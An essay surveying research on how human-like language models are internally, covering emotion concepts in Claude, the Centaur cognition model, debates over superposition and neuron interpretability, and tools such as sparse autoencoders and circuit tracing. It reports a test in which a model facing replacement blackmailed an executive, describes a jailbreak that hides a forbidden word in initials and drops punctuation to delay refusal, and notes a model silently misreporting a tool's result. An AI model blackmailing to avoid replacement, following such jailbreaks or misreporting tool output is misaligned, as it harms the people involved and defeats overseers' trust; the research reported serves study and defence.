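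Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales with no direct link to the senses or movement, they found no sign that the model agreed less. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory scales and 2 of 20 on movement scales. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on visual scales. This pattern supports the suspicion that human writing leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies. But the study tested models such as GPT-4, which are several generations old.

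Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* that a model's size had little effect on how closely its similarity judgements matched people's. They asked each of 77 openly available models 35,000 similarity questions about 128 objects and compared the results with judgements from 12,340 people. Training to follow instructions was among the best predictors of a close match. Part of this may be an artefact, since a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer the questions badly whatever its concepts are like. The largest model also had only 42 billion weights, so the result on size may not hold for today's leading systems.

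Models can agree with people on individual ratings but disagree on how the rated items relate to one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of sentences, including sarcasm and slang. The models matched people's ratings fairly well. They matched people less well on which sentences resembled which others, and on that measure they differed from people more than people differed from one another.

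All these maps also simplify how people judge similarity. On a map, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that human judgements of similarity break this rule. People called North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) stresses that similarity also depends on context. So a model could match a person's map exactly and still miss part of how that person compares things.

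### Do capable models converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable models come to represent the world in the same way, even if they differ in design and training data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that appearances are shadows of one underlying reality. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about it both derive from the same beach, so a vision model and a language model may recover the same structure from them. If human brains recover it too, machine minds might become more like ours as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that extending the hypothesis to brains requires a further assumption, and tests that assumption against brain activity.

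A common test of whether two models represent things similarly is to compare nearest neighbours. For example, researchers might pick one photograph from a set of 1,000 with captions. They list the ten photographs that a vision model represents most similarly to it, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption. If four of the listed photographs have their captions on the other list, the overlap is 0.4, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues found that agreement between models rose as models became more capable.

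Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to convergence. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data so that items no longer corresponded, measured how much agreement remained by chance, and corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed about which items were near each other, but not about how far apart those items were.

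Gröger and colleagues' weaker claim, which they named after Aristotle, had met an objection by October 2026. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can itself remove the signs of overall convergence, so whether models converge overall is an open question again. Even researchers sympathetic to the idea of convergence disagree about what the models are converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on its target.

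The evidence that models resemble each other is stronger than the philosophical inference that they reflect a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference. Some of the resemblance may also arise because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so models converge on what people find worth recording. But Nanda and colleagues mention that AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts even though it learned by playing against itself.

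Even full convergence between human and machine concepts would solve only part of the problem of predicting a machine. Shared concepts make it easier to describe what a system is doing, but they are little help in predicting what it will try to do. A burglar and a locksmith, for example, have much the same concept of a lock but different aims.

### Emotion concepts that affect behaviour

Emotions are a better test because they affect what people do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. After some cleaning up, this left one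 pattern of activations for "afraid", another for "proud", and so on.

The patterns respond to meaning and not only to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that some Tylenol had taken all the pain away and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became stronger, although the user still sounded cheerful.

The patterns are also arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. The main difference among them runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The second main difference runs roughly from calm to intense and correlates at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler language programs might show the same layout.

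More importantly, the patterns influence what the model does. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity by its wins, as chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" pattern to the activations for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, an activity that was chosen half the time against an equal rival would then be chosen about 77 percent of the time. Adding the "hostile" pattern lowered the rating by 303 points.

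They also used a test in which the model, working as a company's assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one version it blackmailed him 22 percent of the time. Adding the "desperate" pattern made blackmail substantially more common, and adding the "calm" pattern made it much rarer. (The researchers used an earlier version of the model, because the finished one was too aware of being in a test to blackmail anyone.)

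These results support the view that human psychology helps to predict the Assistant character. Someone who reasoned that desperate people are more likely to do something drastic would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect. But the patterns come from stories about people, so they can only capture the human-like part of whatever drives the model. Sofroniew and colleagues say that blackmail presumably involves many other mechanisms, some of them not human-like. They also stress that the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

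A person who gets bad news in the morning may still be in a bad mood at lunch. The researchers looked for a similar lasting state in the model and did not find one. The model's emotion patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, and the same patterns serve for the user, the Assistant and characters in a story. The model can recover an emotion by looking back at earlier text, which may give the impression of a mood. This difference from people matters in practice because the model can no longer recover the emotion if the software removes that text.

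### Predicting people's choices

Some researchers have tried to make models match human answers directly. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. In these experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, for instance between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Centaur gives a probability to each option a person might choose next.

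On people whose data it had not trained on, Centaur had an average loss, $-\ln(\text{probability})$, of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with about 57 percent for the psychologists' models. Centaur also did better than a psychologists' model when the experimenters replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when they added a third slot machine. When it played a slot-machine game by itself, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8.

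The original Llama, trained on general text with no special preparation, was nearly as good at predicting people in these experiments as the specialists' own models. Its loss was 0.58, equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 56 percent.

Much of the criticism concerns how Centaur predicts people's choices. People have habits, such as repeating a choice or alternating between two, and a program can use these to predict choices without any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialised models even when its input contained no task at all. When the critics removed the history of earlier choices, it did worse than those models in some tasks.

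Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. On all four tasks they tried, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the psychologists' models did. Liu and Ding infer that it doesn't truly understand instructions. The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the transcript still contained the person's earlier choices, and someone who reads "always press J" and then sees the participant press I has good reason to stop believing the order. Centaur also predicted less well with the false instructions than with the real ones, so the instructions did affect its predictions. The experiment does establish that Centaur forecasts what participants will do rather than acting as a participant itself, since a person given that order would simply press J.

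Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur as if it were a participant in an experiment. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. Bowers compares it to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human thought, and that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it.

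Binz and colleagues call Centaur a tool and a step towards a theory of the mind. It has had some success as a tool. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built theories from Centaur's simulated choices in 50 experiments, and some of what they learned carried over to ten experiments with real people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) makes an enthusiastic case for such simulators but argues that researchers must keep checking them against new human data.

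Experiments like these mostly give the participant a goal, such as winning points, so they reveal less about which goals a system picks when free to choose. Systems seem to resemble people less in that choice. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports such a difference.

### Errors that people do not make

Errors are often more informative about a process than correct answers are. Any working method will give 95 for 36 + 59, but different methods go wrong in different places.

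The best-known examples are adversarial inputs, which somebody designs to make a system fail. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes too faint for people to notice. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "dog" by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of typical size 0.1, and adding the results. An attacker raises each pixel value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Every change raises the score, so the total increase is about $10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10$, which may be enough to change the label. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

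Such failures are one reason to doubt that a network which names objects as well as people do also sees them the same way. Bowers and Malhotra (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, made the stronger claim that these networks account for almost no findings in psychology.

Language models can fail in ways that people usually don't. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition also studied a way around its refusals. If a user asked outright how to make a bomb, the model refused. If the user hid the word in the initials of an innocuous phrase and asked the model to put them together, it wrote the word, began to answer, and refused only in the next sentence. The trace suggested that separate paths had supplied the letters, and that the model had no representation of the whole word until it had written it. A person who puts initials together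 usually recognises the word before saying it.

The model was more likely to start refusing at the beginning of a new sentence, so when the researchers told it to leave out punctuation, it carried on for longer. This was one trick on one small model from 2024, and it worked only some of the time. Developers can train a model to resist a trick once they know about it.

People have adversarial inputs too, such as optical illusions and confidence tricks, but they have long experience of these and can warn each other about them. The model's refusal might depend on a full stop, which nobody would have guessed by imagining themselves in its place.

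## What makes the inner workings hard to understand

The Anthropic researchers had traced the model's internal steps, so they could explain why the refusal depended on punctuation. Nobody has such a trace for most of what language models do. A person may be unable to follow a system's workings for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a widely used definition of opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every relevant element of it. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature a person is. Opacity in this sense depends on what the observer knows or can know, so a system can be opaque to a customer but not to an engineer, or opaque this year but not next year.

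In 2016 Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack technical training, and learning algorithms work in a way that fits human reasoning badly. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that even a competent person may fail because a model has too many weights and connections to examine. Burrell treated scale as part of the bad fit, but the two need different remedies, which leaves four kinds of opacity:

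- Secrecy keeps a system from people who could otherwise study it. The owner can end it at any time by giving them the weights.
- Lack of training is a fact about the observer. Education removes it, or the observer can ask an expert.
- Sheer size defeats experts too. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights, and a person who looked at one every second without sleeping would need about 1,000 years. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Extra time is of little use to a person here, but computers can do much of the examining.
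- A missing match between the system's parts and human concepts means that someone can study a part for as long as they like and find nothing that it stands for. Better tools would help if the match exists at some other level, for example in groups of neurons. If it exists nowhere, people would have to learn new concepts.

A developer's own experts have the weights and the training, so they face only size and the missing match.

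Wood and Rebera go further and argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. One of their reasons is that training sets part of the program without a human necessarily overseeing it. This reason is not good enough, because somebody may still find an explanation of a system even if nobody had one at the start. Nanda and colleagues worked out what the waves do in the small network that adds modulo 113, although nobody chose those waves.

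How opaque a system is also depends on what the observer wants to know. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished functional transparency, which is knowledge of the algorithm a program follows, from structural transparency, which is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency, which is knowledge of what happened on one particular run. Developers of a language model have run transparency in full numerical detail, since they can record every activation, but they mostly lack the other two kinds.

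### Neurons with several jobs

The obvious way to find the algorithm is to work out what each neuron represents and then follow the connections. This is hard when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Early studies of image networks encouraged the approach because some neurons responded to recognisable things such as curves or faces, but other neurons were polysemantic. The most famous of these, in an image classifier called InceptionV1 that Google built in 2014, responded strongly to cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

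When a neuron responds to both cars and cats, its connections are ambiguous. Suppose it feeds into a neuron in the next layer with a weight of 0.8. If it responded only to cars, the weight would mean that a car counts as evidence for whatever the next neuron detects. Since it also responds to cats, the weight might be there for cars, cats or both, and other neurons might cancel the unwanted effect. A path through three neurons with two meanings each has $2^3 = 8$ possible interpretations, and a large model has an enormous number of paths.

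Language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

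### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. A network with only two neurons can show how this could work.

Suppose the network has to track five features of a text: whether it is in French, mentions a horse, contains a price, rhymes, or is a contract. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a graph whose axes are the two neurons' activations. The five arrows point at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, the two activations are the coordinates of its arrow's tip. When two are present, their arrows add up.

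The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's arrow and adding the two products. If only one feature is present, the result is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow being read:

| Feature | Arrow | Reading for a French text | Reading for a French text with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.191 |
| Horse | (0.309, 0.951) | 0.309 | 0.618 |
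| Price | (−0.809, 0.588) | −0.809 | 0.191 |
| Rhyme | (−0.809, −0.588) | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| Contract | (0.309, −0.951) | 0.309 | −0.5 |

When only French is present, its two neighbours on the pentagon, horse and contract, each get a false reading of $\cos 72° = 0.309$. Neurons in the next layer can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero, which leaves only French. The same works for each of the other features when it occurs alone, so two neurons can keep track of five features.

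The scheme fails when a French text contains a price. The arrows for French and prices are 144 degrees apart and partly cancel, so each feature reads $1 - 0.809 = 0.191$, and the threshold removes both. The arrow for horses lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, so that feature reads 0.618 and passes the threshold. The network therefore misses both features that are present and wrongly detects a horse. Features with neighbouring arrows don't cause this error. In a French text about a horse, both features read 1.309 and all the others are negative.

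Such errors matter less when the features are rare. Suppose each feature appears independently in 1 percent of texts. Out of 100,000 texts, about 4,800 then contain exactly one feature, which the network identifies correctly, while only about 49 contain exactly two features that are not neighbours. If each feature appears in 20 percent of texts, the numbers are about 41,000 and 10,200. A network that gave each neuron one feature would avoid these mix-ups, but it would have no neurons left for the other three features. Overlap is therefore worth the errors when features are rare. Anthropic researchers recall in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that they found overlap can arise naturally when small networks are trained on rare features.

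Larger networks have far more room for directions that barely overlap. The cosine between two random directions among $n$ neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so with 10,000 neurons the false readings would be around 0.01 instead of 0.309.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. The first neuron in the example becomes more active for French, horses and contracts, and someone who studied it alone would find no connection between them because there would be none. If the features are unrelated and equally common, the five could be arranged around the pentagon in 12 equally good orders, so which features share a neuron would be an accident of training. Researchers who accepted this stopped trying to read neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

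### The case against superposition

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence. He helped find the best-known examples of superposition and now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman praised the essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history."

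Cammarata now thinks that the car and cat neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how the mistake came about. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers had a program generate the picture that activated it most. InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated pictures even when they had little to do with what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the program generate pictures that activated the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what pushes the neuron's activation strongly the other way. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces have the opposite effect. The flames are the most convincing evidence,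 since they have little in common with cats or cars except their shape.

Cammarata also withdrew the example that had introduced superposition to the field. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read, as the next layer does in the pentagon example. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which is as useful for recognising cars as dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons read a feature stored this way.

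Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the deepest layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in the old design. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with improvements that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. In this version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things together.

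He tested this further by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, these 10 should have been hard to interpret. 雷峰网 reports that all of them were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

This is good evidence about that layer but weaker evidence about superposition in general. Overlap helps a network only when features are rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. A network with too few neurons should therefore merge its curve detectors whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true. A harder test would be to reduce the number of neurons in a layer that represents thousands of rare things, such as the names of small towns.

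Some neurons respond to strange mixtures, which Cammarata attributes to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops in training, it grows offshoots, which grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination arbitrary, but a researcher can trace how it developed. Cammarata is less interested in how many jobs a neuron has than in why those jobs share a neuron.

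A chain of plausible steps can connect almost anything with anything. 雷峰网's illustration gets from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many standard methods can produce plausible explanations even of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistics picked out parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Cammarata has some protection against this error because he has watched neurons grow during training and can check whether the links appeared in the order he proposes. Researchers can also test a description more strictly by checking whether it predicts what the neuron does on new text.

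### How clean are the neurons of language models?

Cammarata has done preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, and that another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

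These figures cannot be compared directly with the 1.7 percent of 2023, because the models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed. The result also depends on whether one counts poles or whole neurons. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two clean poles, but could be called polysemantic if counted as a whole. Cammarata warns against taking a single score too seriously. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so how narrow it looks depends on how many weak activations one includes.

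Goodfire published a more systematic study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero for every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent, so most of these neurons could apparently be switched off for any given token without much harm.

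Tigges and colleagues then traced which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, but found that these had only a few roles each.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways. First, another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time. Using random text as the alternative made this test easier, because a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. In a harder test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. These guesses repaired 73 percent of the damage from deleting the neuron that a substitute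 could repair. A description that merely sounded good would probably fail the third test, in which a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Researchers outside Goodfire had reached related conclusions. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which is in the name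 of the software, John the Ripper, and of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The results may depend on the type of model. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary, "dense" models, whereas Cammarata found the two roughly alike. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, suggests that some of the difference arises because mixture-of-experts models sort tokens, and a neuron that receives only one kind of token will look specialised whatever it does. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the model itself.

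The same post repeats Goodfire's switching-off experiment on 23 models. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to be kept for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Goodfire's own model needed 12 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent, because this test included an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

Size was the larger problem. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but an explanation of what they do with a single token still has more parts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models showed the same pattern, though in one of them the number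 rose only 1.4-fold.

### From the parts to the whole

Several researchers denied that Cammarata's essay changes much, and *Media Monitor* (2026) gives three of their reactions in its summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture.

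Potts's complaint that Cammarata's idea was a hunch was fair in October, since Cammarata calls his own essay informal and a working hypothesis. It is less fair now that Goodfire has published measurements, but those measurements mostly don't address the other half of Potts's complaint, or Hilton's complaint.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neuron poles that have a recognisable job, while Hilton describes how much of the model's inner workings anyone understands. A description such as "responds to Colorado" is a few words long, but the neuron's behaviour depends on thousands of weights, which determine exactly what it responds to, how strongly, and how it affects everything after it. *Competing with sampling*, from Hilton's organisation, contrasts the partial, human understanding that most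 researchers seek with full, algorithmic understanding. A full explanation might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, so the plan is for another algorithm to use it, for instance to estimate how often the model will do something. Yampolskiy has argued that people could not comprehend some explanations of an advanced AI.

Even perfect descriptions of all the neurons would not explain how they work together. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, someone could correctly describe one neuron as following a wave of a certain frequency without knowing that the network adds. To find that out, they would have to see that the waves line up only at the right answer. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Descriptions of neurons also leave out a language model's attention layers, which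 move information from one word to another.

A model's knowledge of a fact is spread across a combination of neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons at once to make a model misstate a fact. Most of these neurons represented something connected with the fact, so a researcher can still see what they contribute.

Reading a description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would also take a person about a working year. The model has about 1.3 million neurons, so at 20 words each the descriptions would total about 27 million words. For many questions, a researcher can instead search the descriptions for the neurons that matter to one behaviour. Searching helps much less with showing that the model will never do a certain thing, because any of the neurons might contribute.

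The switching-off experiments have a similar weakness, because loss is an average. Suppose a model's loss rises by 2.9 percent, from 2.00 to 2.058. This could mean that the probability of every correct word fell by about 6 percent, which hardly matters. It could also mean that 99 words out of 100 were unaffected, while the probability of the remaining one became about 330 times smaller. If the weak activations matter only in rare situations, switching them off will barely change the average loss over ordinary text, yet those situations are the ones that worry people who want to rule out disasters.

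Readable neurons are still useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through further training. With readable neurons, researchers don't have to train a second network to untangle the model before they can study it. That could revive ambitious attempts to reverse engineer models, which some researchers had given up. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from such attempts to more practical problems.

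If Cammarata is right, the lack of a match between a model's parts and concepts is a much smaller obstacle than most researchers believed, and the main one left is the model's size. That would make opacity easier to overcome, because AI agents can already describe large numbers of neurons and will probably get better at it. But it would not show that people can predict a model's behavior in situations unlike those the agents studied.

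The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) objects to Goodfire's work in a post titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The post argues that an explanation of a model's behaviour is useful if it tells a researcher more than the prompt alone would, and that the prompt often tells them plenty when the text is familiar. It therefore proposes using harder material, such as nonsense, patterns the model must learn within a single prompt, and prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. For example, an agent might describe a neuron as responding to requests for weapons and be right about every ordinary request, but the neuron might stay inactive when a user hides the word "bomb" in a row of initials. The post also notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

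## What can be read from inside a model

Goodfire's agents described neurons one at a time, but researchers can also read a whole pattern of activations at once. According to Axios, Google DeepMind compares its tools for this to a microscope and uses them to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state." The main methods are sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

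A reading can be plausible and still wrong. It can also be right but irrelevant to the model's behaviour, because a network may hold information that it never uses. Researchers therefore test a reading by changing the activations it is based on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. It takes in the activations $x$ from one layer at one word, and rebuilds them from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$. It first works out a strength $f_i$ for each feature, which can't be negative, and then adds up the directions in those proportions:

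$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts all the numbers in the autoencoder to minimise

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every unit of feature strength, so that a short description is penalized less than a long one. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

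The earlier example of five features in two neurons shows what the penalty does. A French text gives the activations (1, 0). One unit of "French" rebuilds these exactly, but so do 1.618 units of "horse" plus 1.618 units of "contract". The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first description and $3.236\lambda$ for the second, so the autoencoder uses "French", which is correct.

A French text with a price gives (0.191, 0.588). The true description, one unit of each feature, has a penalty of $2\lambda$. But 0.618 units of "horse" give the same point with a penalty of only $0.618\lambda$, so the reading is "horse". The method picks the description with the smallest penalty, which is not always the true one. Such coincidences should be much rarer among thousands of neurons.

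The output is a list of numbered features and their strengths. Somebody still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that such tools "don't speak for themselves." To check a feature, researchers add its direction to the activations or remove it, and see how the model's output changes.

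### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder gives a snapshot of one layer. Circuit tracing, the method behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, follows how features affect one another on the way to a particular answer. It has four steps:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It learns to turn the same inputs into the same outputs, but it builds the outputs from sparse features.
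2. They run the real model on one prompt. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one, they add a correction, so that the two match exactly on this prompt. They also hold fixed which words the model attends to.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight of the connection. A feature of strength 4 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
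4. They draw the contributions as a graph, delete the small ones, and test what remains by changing features in the real model.

Anthropic's researchers used such a graph to investigate a false report by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and did not mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question. This feature influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output did. The model had apparently worked out the answer before using the tool, and then relied on its own result.

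A graph like this explains only one answer to one prompt. The corrections in step 2 represent what the features miss, so a graph with large corrections leaves much of the computation unexplained. Because the method takes the model's attention as given, it also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary of features with ordinary English. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first part, the verbalizer $V$, receives the activations $h$ from one word and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second part, the reconstructor $R$, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

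$$L = \|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction. The finished systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested had 20 to 40 percent of the error that would result from always guessing the average activations.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did turn to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers largely prevented this by first training both parts on ordinary summaries. To check for a hidden code, they then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

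The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model started the next, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and when it did, the model usually ended its second line with "mouse" or "house", though one attempt ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

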